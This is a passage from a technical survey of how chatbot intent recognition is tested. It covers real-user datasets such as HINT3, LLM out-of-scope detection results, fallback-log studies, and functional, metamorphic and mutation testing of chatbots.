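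The benchmarks' original text also limits these tests. CLINC150 has no capitals or final punctuation, MASSIVE is in lower case, and ATIS has no punctuation. A classifier trained on such text may have no examples of question marks in its training data, even though customers may type them. When staff working for Sengupta and colleagues added punctuation to ATIS, BERT still chose the right intents, but its slot F1 dropped by 8.6 points. For instance, in "to Pittsburgh .", it labelled both "Pittsburgh" and the full stop as the name of a city.

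## Sentences collected from deployed chatbots

A deployed chatbot's intents receive very uneven traffic, unlike those in CLINC150, and some have only a handful of training examples. Users also ask about things the developer never considered, or put two requests in one message. To find out how much this matters, researchers hand-label messages from a chatbot's logs.

Real messages can change how classifiers compare. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (2026) compared hand-written patterns with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google LLM, for recognising what students wanted from a course assistant. On synthetic questions, the difference was not statistically significant. On real ones, Gemini had a macro-F1 of 81 and the patterns 62. Requests for an explanation made up 44% of the real questions, but the patterns detected only 9% of them because they recognised little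 beyond the most standard phrasing.

### HINT3

In *HINT3*, Arora, Jain and colleagues (2020) published messages from three live chatbots built by Haptik, the Indian company where they worked. The chatbots were for SOFMattress (mattresses), Curekart (fitness supplements) and Powerplay11 (gaming). Haptik's staff studied old queries and wrote the training sentences to imitate real users. The test sentences are first messages that users sent to the chatbots over 15 days. Ganesh and colleagues mistakenly credit the dataset to "Mehta".

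| Chatbot | Intents | Training sentences per intent | In-scope test sentences | Out-of-scope test sentences | Out-of-scope share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 21 | 16 | 231 | 166 | 42% |
| Curekart | 28 | 21 | 452 | 539 | 54% |
| Powerplay11 | 59 | 8 | 275 | 708 | 72% |

Later studies seem to have used slightly different labels. The accuracies they report are consistent with 144, 532 and 674 out-of-scope sentences (36%, 54% and 69%). With either set of labels, the shares are far above the 18% in CLINC150.

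Most of the published examples are near out-of-scope. Curekart's users asked "Can diabetic patient have it", and a SOFMattress customer asked "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?". All four commercial and open-source platforms in the study assigned the lockdown question to the intent for checking whether the shop delivers to a postcode.

HINT3's labels inflate the out-of-scope share somewhat. Annotators marked every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out of scope, so a customer who asked for a price in mixed Hindi and English counts as asking for something the bot can't do. Annotators also agreed on only 73% to 80% of the sentences, mainly because some intents overlapped, and domain experts settled the rest. Some of the errors in any HINT3 result therefore reflect disagreement about where one intent ends and another begins.

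Arora and colleagues tested Dialogflow, LUIS, Rasa, Haptik's own platform and BERT at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows in-scope accuracy at 0.1, where the systems reject very little, so the figures are close to the best each system could do on valid requests.

| System (2020) | SOFMattress | Curekart | Powerplay11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow | 73.1% | 75.0% | 59.6% |
| LUIS | 59.3% | 72.5% | 48.0% |
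| Rasa | 69.2% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Haptik | 72.2% | 80.3% | 66.5% |
| BERT | 73.5% | 83.6% | 58.5% |

BERT classified about 96% of CLINC150's in-scope sentences correctly. When Arora and colleagues also counted out-of-scope sentences and picked the best threshold for each system, the highest accuracy on each of their datasets was in the low 70s percent. On Powerplay11, a bot that sent every message to fallback would have scored 72%.

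The researchers also removed training sentences that meant nearly the same as another sentence for the same intent. BERT's accuracy on SOFMattress fell from 73.5% to 57.1%, although the remaining 180 sentences covered roughly the same meanings. On Curekart it fell by only 1.3 points. BERT had evidently learned to rely on particular words on SOFMattress. A similar reliance probably explains why all four platforms assigned "20 % discount available on emi" to the intent for paying in instalments (EMI) when the customer was asking about discounts.

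### Studies that kept or dropped the out-of-scope sentences

HINT3 scores from different papers can come from very different tests. *Dynamic Label Name Refinement for Few-Shot Dialogue Intent Classification* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2024) left out the out-of-scope sentences as irrelevant to its task. It had an LLM rewrite confusing intent names before choosing one, and reached 91.9% accuracy on Curekart's in-scope sentences with Llama 3 8B. A bot with that accuracy would handle only about 42% of all Curekart test messages correctly if it had no way to reject any.

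Ganesh and colleagues say they used the complete HINT3 test sets, but their 1,021 sentences are only the in-scope ones, and their prompts included no option to reject a sentence. Given no examples, the best of their 41 models scored 76.0% on Curekart, 73.1% on SOFMattress and 53.7% on Powerplay11.

*Exploring the Advantages of Dense-Vector to One-Hot Encoding of Intent Classes* (2022) kept the out-of-scope sentences and reported the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. An ordinary softmax classifier had an equal error rate of 25.9% on SOFMattress. Giving each intent a random list of numbers as its training target lowered it to 18.6–21.2%, depending on the length of the list. Two LLM studies, from 2024 and 2025, also kept the out-of-scope sentences.

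### Seven LLMs on real requests

*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) tested seven LLMs from Anthropic and Mistral on HINT3 and three Amazon datasets. Two of the Amazon datasets, ALC and ADP, came from a shopping assistant, and the third, OADP, came from a question-and-answer forum. For OADP, the researchers gave the systems only ADP's training sentences, which tested how well the systems handled messages from a new source.

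Each LLM received descriptions of the intents and the training sentences most similar to the user's message, and reasoned step by step before answering. For comparison, the researchers trained SetFit, a small classifier that learns to place sentences with the same intent close together. They trained a second version on damaged copies of the training sentences, labelled as out of scope. For example, "looking for a gaming laptop" could become "looking for a".

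The table gives out-of-scope recall for the two LLMs with the highest averages, the smallest LLM and both versions of SetFit.

| System | SOFMattress | Curekart | Powerplay11 | ALC | ADP | OADP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 65% | 77% | 60% | 95% | 62% | 27% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 74% | 72% | 56% | 96% | 59% | 4% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 38% | 21% | 78% | 15% | 2% | 33% |
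| SetFit | 56% | 29% | 80% | 59% | 2% | 0% | 38% |
| SetFit with damaged copies | 68% | 59% | 67% | 84% | 15% | 0% | 49% |

On the forum questions, five of the seven LLMs rejected at most 2 of the 56 out-of-scope sentences. The average gives those 56 sentences the same weight as Powerplay11's several hundred, so it depends considerably on which datasets a researcher includes. On Powerplay11, the plain SetFit rejected more out-of-scope sentences than any of the LLMs. The researchers chose each system's settings on the same sentences they used for scoring, so all these figures are probably somewhat too high.

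### More intents and broader intents

To find out why LLMs accepted so many out-of-scope sentences, Arora, Jain and Merugu ran a controlled test. They wrote sentences for 20 narrow intents about shopping for laptops. Half the intents were requests for recommendations ("show laptops under 50k") and half were questions about a given product ("are these laptops under 50k"). They made broader intents by merging up to five narrow ones from the same half. They varied how many intents the classifier could choose from and how broad each one was, repeating each setting with ten random selections.

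The LLMs got worse at separating in-scope from out-of-scope sentences as the number of intents grew and as the intents became broader. SetFit declined much less. Broader intents hardly affected the LLMs' in-scope accuracy, so a developer who tested only valid requests would not notice the problem.

A broad intent plausibly gives an LLM more ways to justify a match. "Why was my card declined?" clearly doesn't fit *report lost card*, but it could fit an intent called *card problems*, even if the bot can only block cards. The researchers recommend narrow intents and short lists. These recommendations conflict when the bot's scope is fixed, because splitting a broad intent into narrow ones makes the list longer. The test covered only one subject and 20 narrow intents, so it doesn't show how a bank with 77 intents should balance the two.

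### Sending only doubtful sentences to the LLM

Claude 3 Haiku took 1.7 seconds per sentence and SetFit took 0.03, so Arora, Jain and Merugu also tried using the LLM only for sentences that SetFit classified inconsistently. They ran SetFit up to 20 times on each sentence, randomly switching off 10% of its internal units each time. When the runs disagreed about the intent, they usually sent the sentence to the LLM.

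With Claude 3 Haiku and 20 runs, the hybrid had an average F1 of 0.697, halfway between SetFit trained with damaged copies (0.658) and the LLM alone (0.736), and it took 55% of the LLM's response time. On the forum questions the hybrid gained much less, reaching 0.485 compared with 0.459 for SetFit and 0.619 for the LLM. This is probably because SetFit gave the same wrong answer in every run, so the LLM never received those sentences.

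The researchers also tried a two-step method. First, the LLM picks an intent from a list with no out-of-scope option. Then the method compares the LLM's internal representation of the sentence with those of the chosen intent's training sentences, and rejects the sentence if the average similarity is too low.

### What later models changed

Zaera and colleagues tested their 2025 routing system, which passes uncertain sentences to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, on the same three datasets. The table compares the version that sent the most uncertain sentences to Llama with the two ways of using Mistral 7B from 2024.

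| Dataset and measure | Mistral 7B, one step | Mistral 7B, two steps | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress: out-of-scope recall | 46.5% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| SOFMattress: in-scope accuracy | 84.2% | 76.7% | 75.9% |
| Curekart: out-of-scope recall | 37.6% | 78.2% | 74.4% |
| Curekart: in-scope accuracy | 86.3% | 73.6% | 83.0% |
| Powerplay11: out-of-scope recall | 20.5% | 95.0% | 74.8% |
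| Powerplay11: in-scope accuracy | 68.9% | 41.1% | 55.7% |

The two-step method raised Mistral's overall accuracy on Powerplay11 from 36% to 78%, but only because most of the test sentences are out of scope. With the same error rates, the method would lower overall accuracy for any bot that received less than about 27% out-of-scope sentences. The fine-tuned system's results were more even, but it still misread or rejected more than four in ten valid Powerplay11 requests.

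Zaera and colleagues also labelled 6,492 real messages from their company's system, which has 42 intents. When Llama processed every message, fine-tuning raised its out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and its in-scope accuracy from 76.8% to 85.6%. Out-of-scope precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half the messages Llama rejected were in scope.

Without fine-tuning, newer LLMs probably do better than older ones, but none of these HINT3 studies tested a frontier model from 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, a successor to Claude 3 Haiku, did well on CLINC150's out-of-scope sentences, but crowd workers wrote those. Sali and Toraman's results with GPT-4o on three sets from deployed applications also suggest that newer models do better, but those sets rely on held-out intents.

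### Three months of messages to a bank

HINT3 contains only first messages, so it can't show what happens later in a conversation. *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) studied whole conversations with a Taiwanese bank's chatbot on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot used IBM Watson to recognise intents and answered general questions about topics such as exchange rates, credit cards and housing loans. After cleaning, the log covered 17,136 exchanges with 1,685 users between May and July 2017.

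Two researchers developed codes for what users typed and how the chatbot replied, checked that they applied them consistently, and divided the rest of the log between them. They looked for *non-progress*, meaning exchanges in which the chatbot failed to move the conversation forward. They excluded small talk and other uses outside the bank's service, which made up 5.5% of a slightly larger version of the log, so their failure rates cover only in-scope messages.

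Non-progress occurred in 9.4% of exchanges. It followed 0.4% of button clicks, which made up most of the log, and 25% of typed messages. The chatbot failed in two ways, either acting on the wrong intent or finding no intent and asking the user to rephrase. Combining these two failures with six kinds of message gives the 12 types of non-progress.

| What the user typed | Wrong intent | No intent found |
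|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot expected, in words it couldn't interpret | 43.0% | 45.2% |
| Extra explanation of an earlier message | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| An unfinished message | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| The rest of an unfinished message | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| A message about the previous topic | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| An attempt to start again | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The first row, ordinary requests that Watson misread or rejected, accounts for 88% of the failures. The other rows contain problems that single-sentence tests can't reveal. For example, people often spread one thought over two messages, but the chatbot replied to each message as soon as it arrived.

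In classifier terms, the two columns are wrong intents (47% of the failures) and false rejections (53%). If typed messages failed in the same proportions, Watson assigned the wrong intent to about 12% of them and wrongly rejected about 13%.

After 65% of failures, users dropped the subject, left the conversation or stopped using the chatbot. After the other 35%, they tried the same subject again, for instance by rephrasing, adding words or repeating themselves. In 17.6% of cases, the user did not return within ten days, which the researchers counted as abandonment. About 15% of users abandoned the chatbot at their first failure, and 26% of those who had a second failure in a row abandoned it at that point. The researchers recommend bringing in a person or offering more guidance at the second failure.

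More than half of users left when the chatbot said it didn't understand an extra explanation or the rest of an unfinished message. They were about half as likely to leave when it acted on the wrong intent. This would count against the usual assumption that a wrong action is worse than a fallback, but the two rates correspond to only about 40 and 18 cases. Some users may also have left because they found their answer on the bank's website rather than out of frustration.

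### Sentences that ended in fallback

*Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) examined only the messages that a chatbot had sent to fallback. The chatbot was a German-language smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people. Its functions include placing emergency calls, recording blood pressure and answering general questions. It used Dialogflow to recognise intents, and about 6% to 7% of all requests over six months in 2024 and 2025 ended in fallback.

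The researchers removed duplicates, empty transcripts and answers given in the middle of a dialogue, which left 3,030 sentences from more than 500 people. They then labelled each one by hand.

| What the sentence was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speech not meant for the assistant | 2,138 | 70.6% |
| A clear request that the assistant could serve | 731 | 24.1% |
| A clear request that it could not serve | 103 | 3.4% |
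| Too vague to act on | 52 | 1.7% |
| Several requests at once | 6 | 0.2% |

The largest group includes television adverts and conversations with other people. The assistant should not respond to these, even to ask the speaker to rephrase. Of the 892 sentences that people addressed to the assistant, 731 (82%) were false rejections and 103 were out of scope. Some had transcription errors, such as "Pultmessen" for "Puls messen" (measure pulse), and others had lost their first word because the microphone started too late.

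The researchers worked from transcripts without the rest of the conversation, so their labels are best guesses. Removing duplicates also changed the proportions. The share of speech not meant for the assistant was higher when Schneider and colleagues ran a classifier over all 7,857 original records.

A second classifier could recover many of the rejected requests. One small model trained on the labelled sentences distinguished intended from unintended speech with 90.8% accuracy, and another chose the right skill or fallback label for 84.0% of the intended sentences. The best results from three small LLMs on the same two tasks were 89.1% and 76.2%, but the LLMs were given at most a few examples and the researchers had switched off their reasoning. Shortening the LLMs' list to five candidates lowered accuracy for all three by 3 to 8 points, possibly because the first classifier had left the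 right skill off the list, though the researchers did not check this.

Low match scores also caused false rejections at the Bank of Montreal, according to UX Content Collective, a training organisation for interface writers. The bank's chatbot, built on Amazon Lex, had an intent for locking a card, but it sent customers' requests to fallback when the match score was below 50%, which led to more calls to the contact centre.

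Fallback rates from different operators are hard to compare. The Taiwanese bank's chatbot found no intent in about 5% of exchanges, slightly below the smartwatch assistant's rate. But most exchanges with the bank's chatbot were button clicks, and the rate among typed messages was about 13%. Background speech, on the other hand, inflates the smartwatch assistant's rate. Operators who report a fallback rate should therefore say whether it includes clicks and accidental activations.

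### Failures that fallback logs miss

Even a carefully measured fallback rate does not include false acceptances. If the bank chatbot answers "What interest do I earn on my savings?" with the customer's balance, the log records a successful match with a high confidence score. The same happens when a user makes two requests in one message and the chatbot serves only one of them. In the smartwatch data, multiple requests make up 0.2% of fallbacks, but their share of all traffic may be much higher.

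Users complain about only some of these errors. In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 1,915 goals that employees brought to AIDA, an LLM-based workplace assistant. They counted a goal as failed if any reply was unsatisfactory, even if the employee eventually got the answer. By this standard, 22.3% of goals failed, 27% of them because the assistant misunderstood the language. Yet users gave negative feedback in only 0.9% of sessions with one exchange and 2.65% of longer ones.

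Other LLMs judged most of those goals, and people settled the cases where the LLMs disagreed. Piskala and colleagues warn that this method may miss fluent answers that are factually wrong. People reading a log can also miss them. Li, Yeh and colleagues had no access to users' views, so an exchange they coded as progress may have looked like a failure to the customer.

LeadDesk, whose products include a chatbot platform, tells its customers to look for wrong matches by reading conversations, because the chatbot can't recognise these errors itself. Reading a random sample of accepted messages also gives an estimate of how common wrong matches are. If 2% of accepted messages were false acceptances, a sample of 500 would contain about 10, though the number could easily range from 4 to 16 by chance. To get a usable estimate for each intent, a tester would have to read several thousand messages.

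## Functional tests of whole chatbots: making test sentences and judging replies

Developers who look for errors in a chatbot's logs find them only after customers have run into them. A *functional test* can catch these errors earlier. It is a scripted conversation in which a program sends messages to the running chatbot and compares each reply with the one the tester expects.

Researchers can score a classifier just by comparing labels. A whole chatbot can also fail after its classifier has chosen the right intent, for instance by dropping a slot value or failing to reach the company's systems. Some of these failures don't show in the chat. Clerissi and colleagues describe an appointment bot that confirms a booking and adds it to Google Calendar. If the bot confirmed a booking without adding it to the calendar, a test that checks only the bot's replies would still pass.

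The right reply also depends on what came before. "Checking" makes sense when the bank chatbot has just asked for the source account of a transfer, but means little as an opening message.

### Three tests for the bank chatbot

Companies and researchers widely use a tool called Botium to write and run such tests. A Botium test is a text file in which the tester writes the sentence to send under one marker and the expected reply under another. According to Botium's guide, *Testing Conversational AI*, the test fails as soon as the bot responds differently. The tester can also add the keyword INTENT and the name of an intent, and then the test fails if the bot activates any other intent. Both checks are optional, and a test with neither accepts any reply.

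Three short tests for the bank chatbot could look like this:

| Test | User's turn | Expected reply | Expected intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean request | "Can I transfer 200 to my savings?" | "Which account would you like to transfer from?" | Transfer money |
| The same request with typos | "can i trasnfer 200 to my savigns" | "Which account would you like to transfer from?" | Transfer money |
| Out-of-scope request | "What interest do I earn on my savings?" | "Sorry, I can only help with balances, transfers and lost cards." | Fallback |

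The bot makes a false rejection if it asks the customer with the typos to rephrase, and a false acceptance if it answers the interest question with a balance.

The two transfer tests stop too early to check the amount, because a bot that recorded the wrong amount would still ask the same question about the source account. To catch that error, the tester adds a turn in which the user replies "checking" and the bot should reply "Do you want to transfer 200 from checking to savings?"

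In the out-of-scope test, the name of the expected intent depends on the platform, and in Rasa also on which mechanism rejected the sentence. Checking the reply is especially useful here, because a chatbot can assign the right label and still give the wrong reply, such as "Could you rephrase?"

A tester can also replace a sentence with the name of a list of sentences. Botium sends every sentence on the list in the user's turn and accepts any reply on the list in the bot's turn. It tries every combination, so a conversation with three user turns and 20 phrasings for each becomes 8,000 tests. According to Botium's guide, a medium-sized chatbot needs more than 100,000 test sentences. Sending them through a website's chat window at three seconds each would take over 80 hours, so the guide recommends testing conversations through the bot's programming interface and checking the window with a small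 subset.

### Where the test sentences come from

Botium can also generate tests automatically from the bot's design files, which supply both the user turns (the training phrases) and the expected replies. For the bank chatbot, it would send sentences such as "Need to make a transfer", which the classifier has already seen in training.

Charm is a tool for Dialogflow bots that starts from Botium's tests and alters the user's sentences. For example, it can translate a sentence into another language and back, or replace words with synonyms (Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues, 2025, *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots*). "Need to make a transfer" might come back from French as "I have to make a transfer". When Rapisarda and colleagues ran both tools on seven open-source chatbots, Botium produced 525 tests and Charm produced 106. Charm often failed to produce tests for intents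 that the user can reach only after an earlier step, so it had few altered sentences for the bots with the longest conversations.

Guichard, Ruane and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Robustness of Conversational Agents using Paraphrases*, made test sentences by replacing one word at a time. Their program looked up neutral synonyms in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and informal ones in an Oxford thesaurus. "I need to book a flight" became "I need to reserve a flight", and "I want to cancel my ticket" became "I want to scrap my ticket". Many synonyms don't fit the sentence, so the program scored each new sentence on six measures, including the number of web search results for it, and discarded those below a cutoff.

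This filter did not work well. Guichard and colleagues showed 60 of the sentences that had passed it to four native or near-native English speakers. A majority accepted 12 of the 45 sentences with neutral synonyms and 6 of the 15 with informal ones. Only about half of the 60 were accepted by at least one speaker. The researchers therefore had the program propose the ten best candidates for each sentence and suggested that people make the final choice.

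They tried the method on AirlineBot, which they built on Microsoft's LUIS platform. They collected 357 sentences from an online survey in which people typed requests as if to an airline's chatbot. They trained the bot on ten sentences for each of its six intents, then sent it reworded versions of those training sentences and, for comparison, ten new survey sentences per intent. The table shows the share of each intent's sentences that the bot recognised.

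| Intent | Training sentences with neutral synonyms | Training sentences with informal synonyms | New sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book flight | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Cancel flight | 55% | 26% | 80% |
| Change flight | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Check time | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Check weather | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Find flight | 100% | 100% | 70% |

AirlineBot mistook many of the reworded cancellation requests for booking requests. The verbs that caused these errors included neutral ones, such as "delete" and "invalidate", and informal ones, such as "nix", "scrub" and "axe".

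The 26% figure overstates the problem for real customers, because few would ask an airline to "nix" a flight. The program can also put the same verb into several of the ten training sentences, so one unknown word can cause several failures. Guichard and colleagues say it is debatable whether a bot should accept "delete" for a cancellation. The test was still useful because a developer can use the list of failures to decide which verbs to add.

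### Simulated users

Scripted tests cover only the problems their writers anticipated. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) makes this argument for simulated users, which are programs that play the customer and respond to whatever the chatbot says.

Salesforce's *BotSIM* describes a rule-based simulator. A language model rewords the training phrases, and the simulated user opens with one of the reworded phrases, then supplies the details the bot asks for. BotSIM held 4,935 conversations with a financial-services bot that comes with Dialogflow CX and has about 70 built-in tests. The larger number does not necessarily mean that BotSIM found more errors. Rapisarda and colleagues noticed that some generated tests are only variations of each other, such as two ways of asking for the same currency conversion.

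Tracer, a newer tool, needs no access to the bot's design or training phrases. It works through a chat connection, as an outside user would. PyPI's *TRACER*, the tool's page in the public index of Python software, sets out the steps:

1. Tracer sends a few confusing messages to learn the bot's language and its fallback reply.
2. An LLM chats with the bot to find out what it can do, by default in three conversations of up to eight turns.
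3. If the bot gives its fallback reply, the LLM rephrases the message. If the bot falls back again, the LLM changes the subject.
4. The LLM merges what it has learned into a map of the bot's functions.
5. From this map it writes profiles of simulated users, with goals and details such as a pizza's size and toppings.

A second program, Sensei, then has an LLM play each profile in conversation with the bot. Human testers write the conditions these conversations must meet (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *AdaT2*). In *Automated Exploration of Conversational Agents for the Synthesis of Testing Profiles*, Sotillo del Horno, del Pozzo and colleagues (2025) report that Tracer modelled the chatbots accurately and that its tests found existing errors.

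Tracer's exploration doesn't measure false rejections well. If the bot rejects a valid request and then accepts the LLM's rewording, the map still shows the function as working. If the bot rejects both, the function may be missing from the map, in which case no simulated user will ask for it. Tracer uses out-of-scope sentences in the first step only to identify the fallback reply, so a tester who wants to know how often the bot accepts requests it can't serve has to write profiles of users who make them.

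### Judging the reply

A program can generate thousands of test sentences, but testing also requires a rule for deciding whether the chatbot's reply to each one is right. Software testers call this rule a *test oracle*, and they call the difficulty of finding a good one the *oracle problem*.

The simplest way to judge a reply is to compare it with an exact text. Rapisarda and colleagues ran every generated test 15 times and inspected the failures by hand. They judged that 39% of Botium's tests and 18% of Charm's were wrong, meaning they could fail even when the bot behaved correctly. Most of Botium's wrong tests were for one room-reservation bot, where 80% of 233 tests were wrong. Across the other six bots, about 7% were wrong.

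The room-reservation bot sometimes opens with "Hi" and sometimes with "Good day", so a test that expects one greeting fails whenever the bot uses the other. Other tests failed because an earlier test had left data in the system, or because they skipped a step. For example, the first message in one Botium test of a currency converter was "now into Euros", with no amount given beforehand. The converter reasonably replied that the request was invalid, and the test failed.

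CTG, the tool that Rapisarda and colleagues built, avoids most of these problems by recording the bot's replies and checking for the same ones later. Only 5% of its tests were wrong. But if a reply was wrong when CTG recorded it, the test will pass as long as the bot repeats the mistake. Lists of acceptable replies also help if the bot chooses from a fixed set, but a tester can't list every reply that an LLM might write.

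Checking whether the chatbot chose the expected intent avoids the problem of varied wording in replies. It suits tests of typos and out-of-scope requests, which mainly check the classifier's choice. It doesn't catch a wrong amount or a misleading reply, including one from an LLM agent that handles fallback. The tester also needs access to the intent the platform assigned to the sentence.

### Comparing two replies

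A *metamorphic relation* lets a tester look for errors without knowing the right reply. It states how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs. For rewording, it is

if sentence B is a paraphrase of sentence A, then output(A) = output(B)

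Josip Bozic and Franz Wotawa applied this idea to chatbots in 2019. One of their relations, as Lin and colleagues summarise it, requires a chatbot to behave the same way after synonyms replace the keywords in a request. For the bank chatbot, a tester sends "I've lost my card" and "I've misplaced my card" in separate conversations. If the bot blocks a card in one and falls back in the other, at least one response is wrong. If a bot varies its wording, the tester has to compare the intents or the meaning of the replies rather than their exact words.

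The method fails when the altered sentence has a different meaning from the original. "Change" can be a synonym of "transfer", as when a passenger changes trains, so a program that ignores context could turn "I need to transfer some pounds" into "I need to change some pounds". Most people would read that as a request for foreign currency, and the bank chatbot has no intent for such requests. The table shows the results of applying the synonym relation to two bots, one of which handles both sentences correctly.

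| | Correct behaviour | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I need to transfer some pounds" | Transfer money | Transfer money | Transfer money |
| "I need to change some pounds" | Fallback | Fallback | Transfer money |
| Result of the test | | Fail | Pass |

Bot A fails the test even though it is right both times, while Bot B passes despite making a false acceptance. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) contains a milder case of the same drift, in which "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The pet stood onto the mat".

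If a test only checks that a bot gives matching replies to paraphrases, the bot can also pass by making the same mistake twice. For example, it would pass if it answered both "I've lost my card" and "I've misplaced my card" with an account balance.

Cho and colleagues measured how often such tests raise false alarms. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on three LLMs. The models did language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rather than running as chatbots. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and found that about 60% were real errors and the rest were false alarms. Tests with human labels found more errors overall, but the metamorphic tests caught some that the labelled ones missed.

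Under most relations in the catalogue, the output should stay the same, but under some it should change, for example after a program replaces keywords with unrelated terms. A tester could use such replacements to make out-of-scope sentences. "I've lost my card" might become "I've lost my umbrella", and a bot that still offers to block a card has accepted a request it should have rejected. Someone must check these sentences too, because a replacement such as "I've lost my wallet" may well be a reason to block a card.

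### An LLM as the judge

For bots that run on LLMs, researchers increasingly use another LLM as the oracle. One reason is that the intent alone may not determine the right behaviour. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a banking agent may raise a customer's cash-withdrawal limit only after the customer has confirmed two of four personal details. If the customer has confirmed only one, the agent should not yet raise the limit, even though the request is the same.

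The AdaT² method starts with exploratory conversations. An LLM extracts rules from the agent's replies, such as its reasons for refusing a request, and writes tests with conditions for success and failure. Some tests include a deliberate change, such as leaving out a required detail. After each test, a judge LLM reads the conversation and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.

On four simulated service agents, between 63% and 83% of the tests were valid and expected only behaviour that the agent's instructions, code or knowledge base defined. An earlier method, AgentEval, left the LLM to infer more of the expected behaviour, and only 48% to 68% of its tests met both conditions. Many of them relied on general conversational habits, such as asking for a missing value, that the agent's rules didn't mention, so an agent could fail them without breaking any of its rules.

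An expert confirmed a fault in 12 test conversations with the unmodified agents, and 10 of these came from tests with a deliberate change. But AdaT² learns the rules from the agent's own replies, so it depends on the agent following them most of the time. An agent that consistently misstates a rule could pass a test based on its misstatement.

### Training phrases and unfamiliar wording

A bot that passes tests made from its own training phrases may still fail when customers use other words. Cyara, which owns Botium, warns against such tests in *4 DOs and 3 DON'Ts for Chatbot Testing Strategies*. It advises developers to train on 80% of their sentences and test on the other 20%. An intent with ten example sentences then has only two for testing, and a bot that understands two thirds of the ways customers phrase the request would pass both tests 44% of the time. For very small sets, Cyara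 suggests rotating the sentences, so that each one is used as a test while the bot trains on the others.

The AirlineBot results support the objection. The bot recognised every reworded training sentence for checking the weather and finding a flight, but only eight of ten new sentences about the weather and seven of ten about flights. These samples are small, but a larger set of unused survey sentences gave similar figures, 70% and 76%. The rewording changed only one word in each training sentence, so it did not test the bot on other ways people ask about the weather. Guichard and colleagues also found that rewording independent sentences exposed errors caused by users' spelling and grammar, which rewording the training sentences had not exposed.

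Adding the reworded sentences to the training data widened the gap. The table compares this with adding 15 more survey sentences per intent. The middle column covers new cancellation requests with informal synonyms, and the last column averages the six intents' recall on unused survey sentences.

| Training data | Informal cancellation requests recognised | Average recall on unused survey sentences |
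|---|---|---|
| Original ten sentences per intent | 36% | 82% |
| With 15 more survey sentences per intent | 52% | 88% |
| With reworded training sentences | 95% | 78% |

With the reworded sentences added, the bot did slightly worse on sentences that people had written themselves. A developer who tested only with informal synonyms would have missed this decline and concluded that the reworded sentences had nearly solved the problem. The program had added up to 80 sentences for one intent and fewer than 30 for others. The two intents with the fewest additions lost the most recall, so the imbalance may explain part of the decline.

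Salesforce got a better result by adding only misclassified rewordings to the training data. It first trained a six-intent bot on 150 sentences per intent, then tested it on ten times as many rewordings produced by a language model. Retraining the bot with the rewordings it had misclassified raised F1 on separate handwritten sentences for all six intents, and most for the weakest ones. Rewordings of training phrases can therefore reveal weaknesses that also affect unfamiliar sentences, at least when a model rewords them more freely than by replacing one word.

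Tests with unaltered training phrases still show whether a change to the bot has broken a conversation that used to work, and whether two intents have such similar examples that the bot confuses them. They are least useful for testing fallback, because training phrases mostly illustrate requests that the bot supports. Rapisarda and colleagues observe that the tools that start from these phrases therefore often never trigger the fallback intent. Of the three bank tests, Botium could generate the clean transfer request and Charm might produce a variant of it, but a person would probably have to write the question about interest.

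## How much the functional tests miss

When a chatbot passes all its tests, either the chatbot works or the tests are too weak to expose its faults. *Mutation testing* measures how well the tests detect faults. A program makes copies of a working chatbot, called *mutants*, and plants one defect in each. The tester then runs the same tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the tests have detected, or "killed", it.

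Some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, changing an intent's priority makes no difference if no other intent competes for the same sentences. No test can detect these *equivalent* mutants, so researchers look for them by hand and leave them out of the score:

mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

### Four defects in the bank chatbot

Suppose the bank chatbot runs on Dialogflow and has the three handwritten tests described earlier: a clean transfer request, the same request with typos, and a question about interest. The table shows which tests would detect each of four planted defects. The last column covers a second set of tests that a tool like Botium generated from the bot's training phrases.

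| Planted defect | Handwritten tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback intent deleted | The interest question fails | All pass |
| Lost-card intent deleted | All pass | The lost-card tests fail |
| Training phrase "Need to make a transfer" deleted | The request with typos may fail | The test that sends this phrase may fail |
| Transfer amount made optional | All pass | A test that gives no amount may fail |

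Without a fallback intent, the interest question matches nothing, so the bot doesn't send the apology that the handwritten test expects. The generated tests miss this fault because they contain only requests the bot should accept. They do catch the deleted lost-card intent, which the handwritten tests miss because none of them mentions a card.

Whether the handwritten tests detect the deletion of one training phrase depends on the classifier. The clean request would probably still score well, but the one with typos may have been only just above the threshold. The tests miss the mutant that makes the amount optional because both transfer requests include the 200. In total, they detect one or two of the four mutants, a score of 25% or 50%.

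Botium can also add a check that fails a test if the bot gives any of its "I don't understand" replies, according to Botium's *User Manual*. This catches valid requests that the bot wrongly rejects, but it can't reveal a deleted fallback intent, because a bot without one never sends those replies.

### Which defects go unnoticed

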